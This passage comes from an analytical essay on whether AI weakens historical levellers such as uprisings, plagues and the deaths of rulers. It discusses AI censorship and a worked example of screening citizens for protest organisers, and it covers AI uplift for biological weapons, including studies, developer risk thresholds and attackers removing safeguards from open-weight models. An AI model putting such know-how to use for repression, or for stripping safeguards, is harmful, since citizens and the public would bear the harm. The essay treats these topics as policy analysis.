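Gohdes's 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, which summarises her book, explains the difference by what each policy offers a government. An open network lets it read messages and find individuals, while a shutdown disrupts the opposition's coordination and hides atrocities, which is useful during a large offensive. The Syrian government timed its shutdowns to match such offensives, and digital surveillance mattered less where it had people on the ground to gather intelligence. These are correlations, since the government chose where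 to cut the connection and may already have planned more indiscriminate violence there.

A network shutdown also deprives the government of information that people would have revealed in their messages. This makes it hard for rulers to disrupt a spreading protest and monitor it at the same time. AI could make this easier by blocking individual messages within seconds while leaving the network running, so that police could keep watching people who were unable to organise.

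### Language models as censors and informers

Governments can use facial recognition to identify people at a protest, and language models to read what people write before it begins. Older censorship software relied heavily on lists of forbidden words, which Chinese internet users evade with puns, historical allusions and proverbs. A language model that can interpret these is much harder to evade.

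In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts prepared for a language model that would flag sensitive content. The priorities included pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which can lead people to protest even without an ideology. One flagged text used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a leader when he loses power. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help develop and promote a tool for monitoring foreign social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. These cases show that people are building such systems, but not how well they work.

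The main change may be the number of suspects a government can investigate. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 5,000 could organise an uprising. A system that flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would identify 4,950 organisers and about 500,000 innocent people as suspects. No secret police could investigate all of them by hand, but AI agents could read each suspect's messages and travel records. If this second check were as accurate as the first, it would leave about 4,900 organisers and 5,000 innocent people, few enough for a police force to arrest them all.

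These numbers are invented. The second check helps that much only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading data, they will make many of the same mistakes.

### Frightened citizens and bad data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that misleading data is a serious problem for dictators and that AI can make their decisions worse. Democracies also use biased algorithms, but people harmed by them can protest, sue or vote. In a dictatorship, people harmed this way tend to keep quiet, so nobody at the top learns about the mistake. Farrell says he wrote *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) out of frustration with the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI favours authoritarian rule.

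The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument using Chinese censorship data. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship when it learned from text written by people who were already censoring themselves. The loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people suddenly began to express views they had been hiding. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, though data from freer countries helped.

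Repression may also leave a ruler with worse advisers. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, repression lowers the immediate danger to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser wouldn't fear for its career, but it could still be wrong if its developers trained it to please him or local officials gave it false reports.

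These arguments apply more strongly to measuring public opinion than to finding organisers. Millions of people can easily pretend to like the government, so a ruler may badly misjudge how popular he is. Organisers have to reveal their plans to someone, and the more people they recruit, the more evidence they leave. Phone locations and payments are also harder to fake than praise for the government, so a ruler who misjudges public opinion could still identify organisers.

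*Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* (Chen and Zhan) argues from evidence in China that pervasive monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect fades as they learn how risky disobedience actually is. Better enforcement could slow the fading, since people would learn that the system usually catches those who disobey.

Organisers can use AI too. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that no one risked arrest by appearing on screen. In 2020, a Belarusian developer showed how software might identify riot police behind their masks, which would worry officers who expect the government to fall. AI can also help a small group write leaflets, translate them and plan a march. But the government usually controls the phone network and the prisons, so equal access to AI doesn't give both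 sides equal power.

### Nepal and Iran

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms that had failed to register, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth. On 8 September, thousands marched in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew. The next day, Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned as crowds burned parliament and other government buildings. Protesters debated who should replace him on the chat platform Discord, and on 12 September the former chief justice Sushila Karki became interim prime minister. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

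The ban gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day, and everyone knew that the others had it too. In Granovetter's terms, it probably lowered many thresholds at once, and the killings seem to have lowered them further. Finding the organisers earlier would not have helped the government much, because they had announced the march openly. A good forecast of public anger could have helped more, by persuading ministers to drop the ban. Nepal was a democracy without anything like China's surveillance, so its uprising is weak evidence of what a mature surveillance system would prevent.

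Surveillance in Iran did not prevent mass protests. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that the government was using drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to enforce the compulsory headscarf. On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and protests spread across the country within days. On 8 January 2026, as large crowds gathered in many cities, the government cut off the internet. Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them over two days. The government acknowledged 3,117 deaths, while the rights group HRANA counted about 7,000. The crackdown ended the mass protests within days.

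Surveillance failed to prevent the uprising in Iran, and the government survived because its forces were willing to kill. The government had also combined force with an internet shutdown in November 2019, when it cut access for a week during a mass crackdown, as Gohdes describes in the CPH Tech Policy Brief. She also finds that nationwide shutdowns around the world go together with more state repression. Surveillance could still help Iran's police identify protesters afterwards, but the government also needed soldiers who would obey orders.

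Nepal and Iran are a biased sample, because both had uprisings. If surveillance stops a protest when only three people know about it, neither journalists nor researchers will record it. The Chinese studies partly avoid this problem by comparing places with more and less surveillance, although they mostly measure local unrest and arrests. The evidence is therefore consistent with surveillance preventing many small protests but often failing when a shock angers most of the population at once.

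In November 2022, a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi set off protests in many Chinese cities against the government's strict Covid controls. Police used phone data to trace participants, and the protests soon stopped. Although the government had contained the protests, it abandoned most of the controls within weeks, removing the reason for the protesters' anger.

### Watching people and changing what they want

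A government can prevent protests by watching people, persuading them that it deserves their support, or shaping what they want. Surveillance alone doesn't change private opinions. In the example of the ten people, suppose cameras raise everyone's threshold by one, from 0 to 9 to between 1 and 10, so nobody protests. If the cameras fail for a day and everyone knows it, the thresholds return to their original levels and all ten protest. If the government had instead won over the five most cautious people, at most five would protest when the cameras failed.

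A regime that only watches people may therefore leave discontent in place, which could turn into an uprising if its surveillance system breaks or its police hesitate. Persuading people is safer for the ruler but harder. Noema's *China’s ‘responsive’ authoritarianism* reports that official attempts at online persuasion in China can backfire when social media users creatively mock them. A language model could tailor its arguments to each person and learn which ones worked, but people who know the government runs it may not trust what they read.

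AI could also shape what people want in a less visible way, by influencing what they learn. In 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign language models on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often and tended to give shorter, less accurate answers. People who have never heard of an earlier protest have no grievance about it to hide. If children grew up with such a model as their main teacher, it might reduce opposition in a way that cameras can't, but these models are too new for anyone to have measured an effect over a generation.

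The AI systems of December 2026 probably suppress many planned uprisings in countries with strong surveillance, but preserve sudden ones that begin with a widely shared shock. Governments still make mistakes that anger almost everyone, and they still need people to make arrests and face crowds. Much more capable AI could suppress sudden uprisings too, if it monitored nearly everyone, warned rulers before they blundered and controlled forces that would obey orders. Persuasion would prolong the suppression, because fewer people would be waiting for the system to fail.

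## How plague raised wages and whether it could again

Neither surveillance nor a loyal robot army would stop a plague, because a plague doesn't depend on organisers or on soldiers changing sides. The Black Death, the outbreak of bubonic plague that reached Europe in 1347, reduced inequality by making workers scarce. The chance of this happening again depends on how likely another such plague is and on whether employers would still need the survivors.

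### Wages and wealth after the Black Death

The plague killed about 40% of Europe's population, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). Crops went unharvested and building stopped. English real wages fell by about 20% in two years because prices jumped while a new law held pay down, but they later recovered and kept rising until the middle of the fifteenth century. In Florence, which let urban wages rise, real wages increased by 87% for unskilled workers and 27% for skilled workers between 1348 and 1350.

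These figures probably overstate how much better off people became. They come mostly from large building projects and large farms, and they record daily pay, not yearly earnings. The English seem to have worked fewer days a year after the plague. Some historians think they chose more leisure, while others think they couldn't find steady work.

Wealth became more equal too. The richest tenth's share fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% by 1450, although this estimate is based on data from a few parts of Italy. For comparison, the two world wars and the Great Depression together cut the richest tenth's share in Europe from about 90% to 60%.

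The most detailed evidence comes from Tuscan property-tax records, which the economic historian Guido Alfani reviews in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*. He uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. In the city of Prato, the index fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. By 1402 it had risen to 0.743, above its 1325 level, but it later settled at a lower level. In the nearby village of Santa Maria Impruneta, it fell from 0.556 to 0.357 and did not return to its old level until the eighteenth century.

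Higher wages explain only part of this. Most European families divided an estate among all heirs, so a wave of deaths broke up large properties. Many heirs received land they could not or did not want to farm, and sold it when ordinary workers had more money to buy it.

### A model of scarce labour

A simple model shows how deaths raise wages. Let output Y depend on a fixed amount of land T and the number of workers L:

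Y = T^0.4 × L^0.6

If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, the wage is

w = 0.6 × (T/L)^0.4

When a third of the workers die, L falls to two-thirds of its old value and the wage rises by a factor of (3/2)^0.4, or about 18%. Total output and the rent on each acre both fall by about 22%, because fewer people are left to farm the land.

Inheritance rules mattered a lot because cheaper land doesn't necessarily make landlords poorer relative to workers. If a third of the landlords die as well and the others inherit their estates, each survivor has half as much land again. This more than makes up for the lower rent, so the average landlord's income rises by 18%, the same as the worker's. If every estate instead keeps one owner, the landlord's income falls by 22% while the worker's still rises by 18%. Inequality falls further if the heirs split the estates or sell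 them to workers.

The formula also assumes that employers can replace labour with land fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution, which measures this ease, is 1 here. Jedwab and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.6 for England between 1200 and 1750, which means that employers found it harder to replace workers with land. With that figure and the same starting shares of income, the wage rises by 28%, rent falls by 35%, and workers' share of income grows from 60% to 66%. English wages eventually rose much more than this, partly because plague kept returning and the population kept shrinking for a century.

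### Where plague did not level

Mexico may have lost more than 80% of its people in the epidemics that followed the Spanish conquest. In the model above, a loss of 80% would raise wages by about 90%. Yet real wages stagnated throughout the sixteenth century, probably because the Spanish forced people to work. Wages rose only in the seventeenth century, when the labour market became somewhat freer.

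European landlords tried coercion too. In 1300 about half of England's people were serfs, legally tied to a lord's land, but by 1500 only a few thousand were. Landlords as a group wanted wages to stay low, but each did better by hiring a neighbour's workers than by leaving his own fields empty. Workers moved wherever pay was better and accepted the fines. In eastern Europe, landlords imposed or tightened serfdom instead. One explanation is that the east had fewer and weaker towns, so a serf who ran away had fewer places to go. A shortage of workers makes forced labour more valuable to landlords but also gives workers better alternatives, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

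Even without replacing workers, AI could tip this balance towards employers by making a wage cap much easier to enforce than it was in 1349. A medieval king had little chance of finding out that a farmer was paying his harvesters more than the law allowed. A modern government could use AI to search payment records for illegal raises and phone location data for workers who had left their jobs. It would still have to resist lobbying from employers desperate for staff.

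When plague returned to northern Italy in 1629, it killed 30–35% of the population and about 60% of Verona's, but this time wealth inequality did not fall. Alfani compares five infected cities with Cherasco, which escaped the plague, and finds no visible difference in their inequality trends. In Ivrea, where unusually good records survive, inequality dipped during the epidemic but by 1632 was higher than before it.

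By then many wealthy families had learned to protect themselves with legal arrangements that passed most of an estate undivided to the next generation. Alfani told the CUNY Graduate Center (2022) that the richest families "were ready". Large modern fortunes have similar protection because they consist mostly of company shares, and a company doesn't break up when its owner dies.

Wages did not rise, even in Milan, where about 46% of the population died. Alfani suggests that employers' demand for labour fell along with the supply. The plague killed skilled craftsmen and the merchants who organised production, and investors moved their money from workshops into land. Competitors in northern Europe, which had lost far fewer people, took over Italian markets. He acknowledges that much of this explanation is hypothetical.

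The Black Death did not help workers everywhere. Spain had plenty of land and few people before the plague, so the deaths relieved no land shortage, but they did disrupt trade and farming. Spanish income inequality rose for about four decades. Egyptian farming depended on irrigation works that took many people to maintain, and the system decayed when those people died. Alfani reports a jump in Cairo wages after the plague, while Jedwab and colleagues report a fall in the following century. Both could be right if the jump was brief.

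A modern economy probably resembles Egypt's irrigation system more than England's wheat fields, because its power grids, hospitals and chip factories need specialists who are hard to replace. Losing a third of them could cut output so much that the survivors' wages would fall despite the shortage of workers.

### What COVID-19 did to inequality

In *Pandemics and inequality*, Alfani (2020) predicted early in the pandemic that COVID-19 would increase inequality. The disease would kill too few people to make labour scarce, while lockdowns would hurt low-paid workers most because they could rarely work from home.

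He was right about the deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and many of those who died had already retired. In the model, losing 0.2% of workers raises wages by less than 0.1%. Even the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed perhaps 3% of the world's population, would have raised wages by about 1%.

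Covid-19's effect on inequality was more mixed than Alfani expected. Tens of millions of people in poor countries fell into extreme poverty in 2020, while rising share prices enriched shareholders. But many rich countries gave households so much money that disposable incomes became more equal for a time. Counting this aid, American poverty fell to a record low in 2021, then rose sharply when the payments ended. Low-paid Americans also got unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, as reopening businesses competed for staff.

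Those raises show that scarce labour can still push up pay for the lowest earners. But the scarcity came mainly from people changing jobs or leaving work and from strong consumer spending, not from deaths. We can therefore learn more from COVID-19 about government policy than about what a modern Black Death would do.

### Adding machines to the model

Now suppose machines can do exactly the same work as people and already do nine units of it for every unit people do, making ten in total. If a third of the people die, total work falls only to about 9.67 units, and the wage rises by a factor of (10/9.67)^0.4, or about 1.4%.

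Even that rise assumes nobody builds more machines. If employers can get as many as they want at a constant cost, they won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Employers could make up for all the deaths by adding less than 4% to their stock of machines, and once those machines arrived, the wage would not rise. This calculation quantifies Scheidel's remark about building more robots.

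Machines may be imperfect substitutes for human workers, because people may prefer a human nurse or the law may require a human judge. The table shows how much wages rise after the same loss of a third of the workers, for different elasticities of substitution between people and machines. In every row, 90% of what employers spend on work initially goes to machines. An elasticity of 5 means that if human wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, employers use about 5% more machine work per hour of human work.

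| Elasticity between people and machines | Wage rise if the number of machines is fixed | Wage rise if machines are available at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 46% | 42% |

With an elasticity of 2 or less, wages rise by more than 18%, the increase in the version without machines. Employers can't easily replace what the survivors offer, and building more machines hardly changes this. So plague can still raise wages in a highly automated economy, depending on how well machines could do the jobs that people still had.

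But a large wage rise would not necessarily reduce inequality much. In all these examples, wages start at only 6% of total income, and the other 94% goes to the owners of land and machines. Even in the bottom row, where wages rise most, the owners' income falls by only about 2%, compared with 22% for landlords in the version without machines. Plague could make nurses and judges much better paid and leave the largest fortunes almost untouched. Owners would also have less financial reason to prevent a plague, though they would still have their own health to protect.

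As of December 2026, no economy is close to this level of automation. Automation could advance unevenly, with software replacing office staff long before robots could replace cleaners and builders. A plague during that period might still raise wages for manual work.

### What AI has done for epidemic defence

Common antibiotics cure most cases of bubonic plague if doctors give them early, while about half of untreated patients die. The remaining danger comes mainly from new diseases, and AI has so far helped most with detecting them and designing treatments.

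On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, which uses machine learning to search news reports and airline data, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. If infections double every week, acting on such a warning three weeks earlier leaves an eighth as many cases to contain. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and the Chinese authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the new virus was spreading between people.

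AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shape of most proteins from their genetic sequence, which helps researchers find targets for vaccines and drugs. In 2023, researchers at Harvard and Oxford described EVEscape, a model that used only pre-pandemic data to anticipate many of the mutations that later helped the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. Other AI tools design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, although most designs still fail in the laboratory.

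Faster design would not have made the first COVID-19 vaccines arrive much sooner. Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. But the design was this quick because of years of earlier research into related viruses, and AI might save far more time on a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus.

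Testing took most of those months. About 30,000 people joined Moderna's main trial, and the final analysis had to wait until 196 of them had developed COVID-19. AI can pick better vaccine candidates and help recruit volunteers, but it can't make side effects appear sooner. Regulators could shorten trials if they came to trust computer predictions of safety, which would take a long record of correct predictions.

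Manufacturing was the other delay. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Factories that could switch quickly to a new vaccine would help a great deal, and so would robots that could build and run those factories, but better protein design alone would not provide either.

Governments and vaccine developers aim to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time if nothing slowed it. During those first months, people would still depend on tests, masks, clean air and staying apart.

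### Engineered pathogens

People could also use AI to help engineer a pandemic. Natural selection doesn't favor a virus for killing as many people as possible, but someone designing one might aim for that. Such a weapon could kill far more people than any natural disease has in centuries.

The best public experiment on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants spent eight weeks on practical tasks chosen to model the skills that worry biosecurity experts. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically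 significant.

AI helped people get further before they failed. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

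The result is reassuring about beginners using the AI of mid-2025, but that AI is now well out of date. The result is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the volunteers lacked. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in five cases users hid which country they were in while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

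Developers have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 between the two but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

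MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the September verdict rests mostly on exercises in which people tried and failed to get expert-level judgement and guidance from the model. These exercises are slow and expensive, so developers may struggle to repeat them for every new model. A failure could also reflect the testers' skill in using the model as much as the model's limits.

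Safeguards can stop many dangerous requests, but only on models that their developers still control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its restrictions. An attacker who succeeds still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, though automated laboratories could eventually reduce the skill required. The attacker may then have to succeed only once, while defenders, who have far more money and scientists, have to make and distribute billions of doses.

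It is unclear whether AI will make very deadly plagues rarer or more common. They could become rarer in the long run if automated factories and better air filtration let countries stop any outbreak quickly. Before then, tools for designing pathogens may well spread faster than the means of responding to outbreaks.

As of December 2026, AI preserves plague's levelling effect because people still do most of the work. A plague as deadly as the Black Death could still raise wages by making labour scarce, provided the economy kept running and the government didn't hold wages down. Once machines can do nearly every job at a constant cost, AI will suppress this effect whether or not it suppresses the disease, so even an engineered pandemic that killed a third of humanity might not raise survivors' wages.

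## The death of rulers and the turnover of generations

Every ruler who escaped war, revolt and plague has grown old and died. New generations also gradually replace old ones, so a society's views can change even if hardly anyone changes their mind. AI might weaken both effects by helping people live much longer. It might also carry on a ruler's aims after the ruler dies.

### What changes when a ruler dies

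A ruler's effect on the economy is hard to measure, because rulers often lose power when the economy is already doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes unusually after such deaths, the change of leader is probably the reason. They left out assassinations, since a slump might provoke one.

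They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it. Growth always fluctuates, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does. In their model, the variance of the change is

2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

The first term is ordinary fluctuation, where σ is the typical yearly variation in growth (6 percentage points) and T is five years. The second comes from the change of leader, where θ is how much faster growth is under a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other. The observed variance was 31% larger than ordinary fluctuation would produce. If successive leaders are unrelated, so that ρ is zero, this implies a large effect, with θ at about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

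The effect showed up in autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, but not in democracies. It was strongest where autocrats faced no parties or legislature. Chinese growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Growth in Mozambique rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, to 2.4%. But the average change in growth across all the deaths was almost exactly zero, so a bad ruler's death may bring a better one, but not reliably. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken did not look at who owned what, so we can't tell from their results whether these deaths reduced inequality.

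A new ruler can change policy while leaving the regime in place. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) found that a ruler's natural death in office rarely brings down the regime. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still in place a year later, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit, according to their summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* After five years the figures were 76% and 32%. They attribute this to the officials and officers left behind, who had chosen to support the ruler and would risk their own privileges by fighting over his job.

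The comparison makes a ruler's death look less destabilising than it is, because coups and revolts are often attempts to end the regime. A better comparison is with a year in which the ruler stayed alive. We estimated earlier that an autocratic regime has about a 5% chance of ending in an ordinary year, whereas 13% ended within a year of a ruler's death. Over five years the rates are almost the same, at about 23% ordinarily and 24% after a death. But rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, and their regimes were probably safer than most to begin with. We think a natural death puts a regime in some extra danger, though seldom enough to end it. The danger is greater where one man has weakened the party and the army. Of these highly personalised regimes, 22% collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of the others.

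Uzbekistan shows how much can change even when the regime survives. When President Islam Karimov died in 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite installed the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, instead. Mirziyoyev came from the same ruling group and kept it in power, but he also freed some political prisoners, let the currency float and ended most of the forced labour in the cotton harvest.

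This may be fairly typical. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for at least 20 years. Part of this could be a return to normal, since repression usually rises towards the end of a long rule. Democracy is much less likely. It followed within a year in 24% of cases where a ruler had lasted 20 years or more, and in only 8% where he had also concentrated power in his own hands and was at least 65.

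### Caplan's Stalin and Sandberg's average dictator

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian government. In extracts from a book chapter published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in both countries. He concludes that any technology that helps solve the succession problem is a great danger.

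Caplan argues that a totalitarian government can last only if its future leaders still believe in the system. But to keep up with freer and richer rivals, it has to let them see how people live elsewhere, which weakens their belief. A world government wouldn't have this problem because it would have no rivals.

Stalin hoped to live forever and sponsored research into extending life. Caplan thinks that if the research had worked, there would be an 80% chance that Stalin still ruled Russia, according to *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

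Their guest, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He had used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power in a given year. He then modelled a world in which authoritarian rulers don't age. On average, they stayed in power about four years longer than the actual figure of roughly 12 years. Few dictators die in bed, he said, because most are brought down by the ambitious people around them.

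Both men could be right, because an average gain of four years can include a very large gain for a few rulers. Suppose nine out of ten dictators fall to rivals after 10 years, and the tenth dies in office after 30. The average is 12 years. If ending ageing does nothing for the first nine but lets the tenth rule for 70 years, the average rises by only four years, to 16, even though one country in ten has the same ruler for most of a century.

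These numbers are invented, but in the real data, too, death matters most for rulers who last. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among post-Cold War autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups only 10%. Among those who had also concentrated power personally and reached 65, half died in office. Stalin and Mao were among the few earlier rulers who grew this old and secure.

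Sandberg counted years in office, while Caplan was interested in what governments believed and did. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died in 1976, so a count of fallen regimes would show no break that year, although hundreds of millions of people began to live very differently.

Sandberg's estimate also assumes that rivals remain as dangerous as they have been. Life extension could prolong a dictator's rule much more if he no longer had to fear his own guards. An average rule of 12 years with ageing implies about an 8.3% chance of losing power each year, and one of 16 years without it implies about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for roughly two percentage points. Suppose loyal AI forces removed three-quarters of the other dangers. The average ruler would then last about 27 years with ageing and 64 without it, so ending ageing would add 37 years instead of four. The gain could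 be larger still, because this calculation treats the risk of death as constant, when it would be much higher by the end of those 27 years.

But longer lives for rulers could also encourage coups. An ambitious general of 50 may be content to wait for a ruler of 75 to die. If the ruler might live to 200, the general has more reason to act now.

### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because younger people with different views replace those who die. Longer lives would slow only the second process, known as cohort replacement.

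The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) looked for lasting changes of mind in answers to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans three times over four years. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they have settled views but answer a little inconsistently, the first two answers should predict the third about equally well. The results were mixed but fit settled views better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and on high-profile issues. However, four years is short, and small changes could add up over a lifetime.

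The share of cultural change that comes from generational replacement varies by subject. Ted Underwood and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 and found that slightly more than half of the change over time was better explained by an author's birth year than by the year of publication. But the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only about a third of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006 to new generations, and most of it to people changing their minds.

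Suppose adults live for 60 years after coming of age, so that a sixtieth of them are replaced each year, and that 70% of new adults hold a view that only 30% of the dying hold. Replacement then moves opinion by about 0.67 percentage points a year, or 20 points in 30 years. If adult life lasted 180 years and the population stayed the same size, the same gap between generations would move opinion by less than 7 points in 30 years. If replacement had caused half of all change in opinion, and people kept changing their minds at the old rate, total change would slow by a third.

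A few senior people can hold back a field even when most of its members would welcome new ideas. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more. These additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Few of the scientists who died had directly controlled journals or research money, so other researchers seem to have stayed out mostly because they were reluctant to challenge them.

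The study doesn't show that scientists must die for science to advance, since a scientist who retired or moved to another subject might have made room in the same way. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that he worried more about immortal professors than about immortal dictators, and suggested term limits, perhaps with nobody allowed to hold the same job for more than a century. Term limits would work for professors, but a dictator who can already rewrite the constitution would presumably ignore them.

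Sandberg was not very worried about a long-lived society becoming rigid. He thinks people who expect to live for centuries might reasonably be cautious, since they would have time to make changes slowly. Old people today also have old brains, and a real treatment for ageing would presumably keep people's brains young. Wiblin mentioned British research that found political views were stable in middle age but became more changeable again after retirement, and not because of dementia. Sandberg suggested that people who leave a job also leave some of the interests and identity that came with it. If so, people who lived for 300 years and changed careers several times might keep changing their views. But career changes would help least with rulers and owners, who have the most to lose by giving up their positions.

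Fortunes would also stay undivided for longer. At a 5% return, ignoring spending and taxes, a fortune grows about 80-fold in 90 years. If each owner dies after 30 years and splits everything equally between two heirs, eight people each end up with about 10 times the original sum. An owner who never dies keeps the full 80-fold sum and never pays inheritance tax.

### How close longer lives are

The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. He attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and better methods of holding on to power, and links it to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

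On 3 September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing longevity. Putin said through an interpreter that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal. Xi replied that some people predict humans could live to 150 this century. The exchange is good evidence that the subject interests them. But transplants are a poor route to immortality because each operation is dangerous, the drugs that prevent rejection weaken the immune system, and surgeons cannot replace the brain.

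AI is already speeding up parts of the research. In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a specialised language model to redesign two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain markers of this change as the originals. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people and to design a drug against it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on placebo lost some. In January 2026, American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial cell reprogramming, in patients with damaged optic nerves.

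None of this has yet made anyone live longer. Scientists have extended the lives of worms several-fold and of mice by much less, but many treatments that work in animals fail in people. Trials also take years to show whether volunteers live longer. AI could shorten them if it found early signs in the blood that reliably predicted lifespan, though researchers would have to confirm those predictions against actual deaths. The brain is a particular problem because it makes few new neurons.

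Even a very good life-extending drug might not delay succession for long. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk at every age would add about eight years of life. An American man of 72 has about a 3% chance of dying within a year. If his ageing stopped completely, he could expect about 33 more years instead of 13. To live for centuries, he would need to regain a young man's risk of dying and keep it. At a 30-year-old's risk of about 0.2% a year, he would live another 500 years on average.

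With current medicine, then, AI preserves the reset that comes when rulers die. If much more capable AI does decades of biological research in a few years, today's middle-aged rulers could benefit. They could also get treatments before the public if they were willing to take the risk.

### An AI as the ruler's heir

A ruler who can't avoid death can try to choose his successor, but an heir may gather supporters and take over early, so most autocrats avoid naming one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried a careful handover. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he passed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but stayed on as head of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies.

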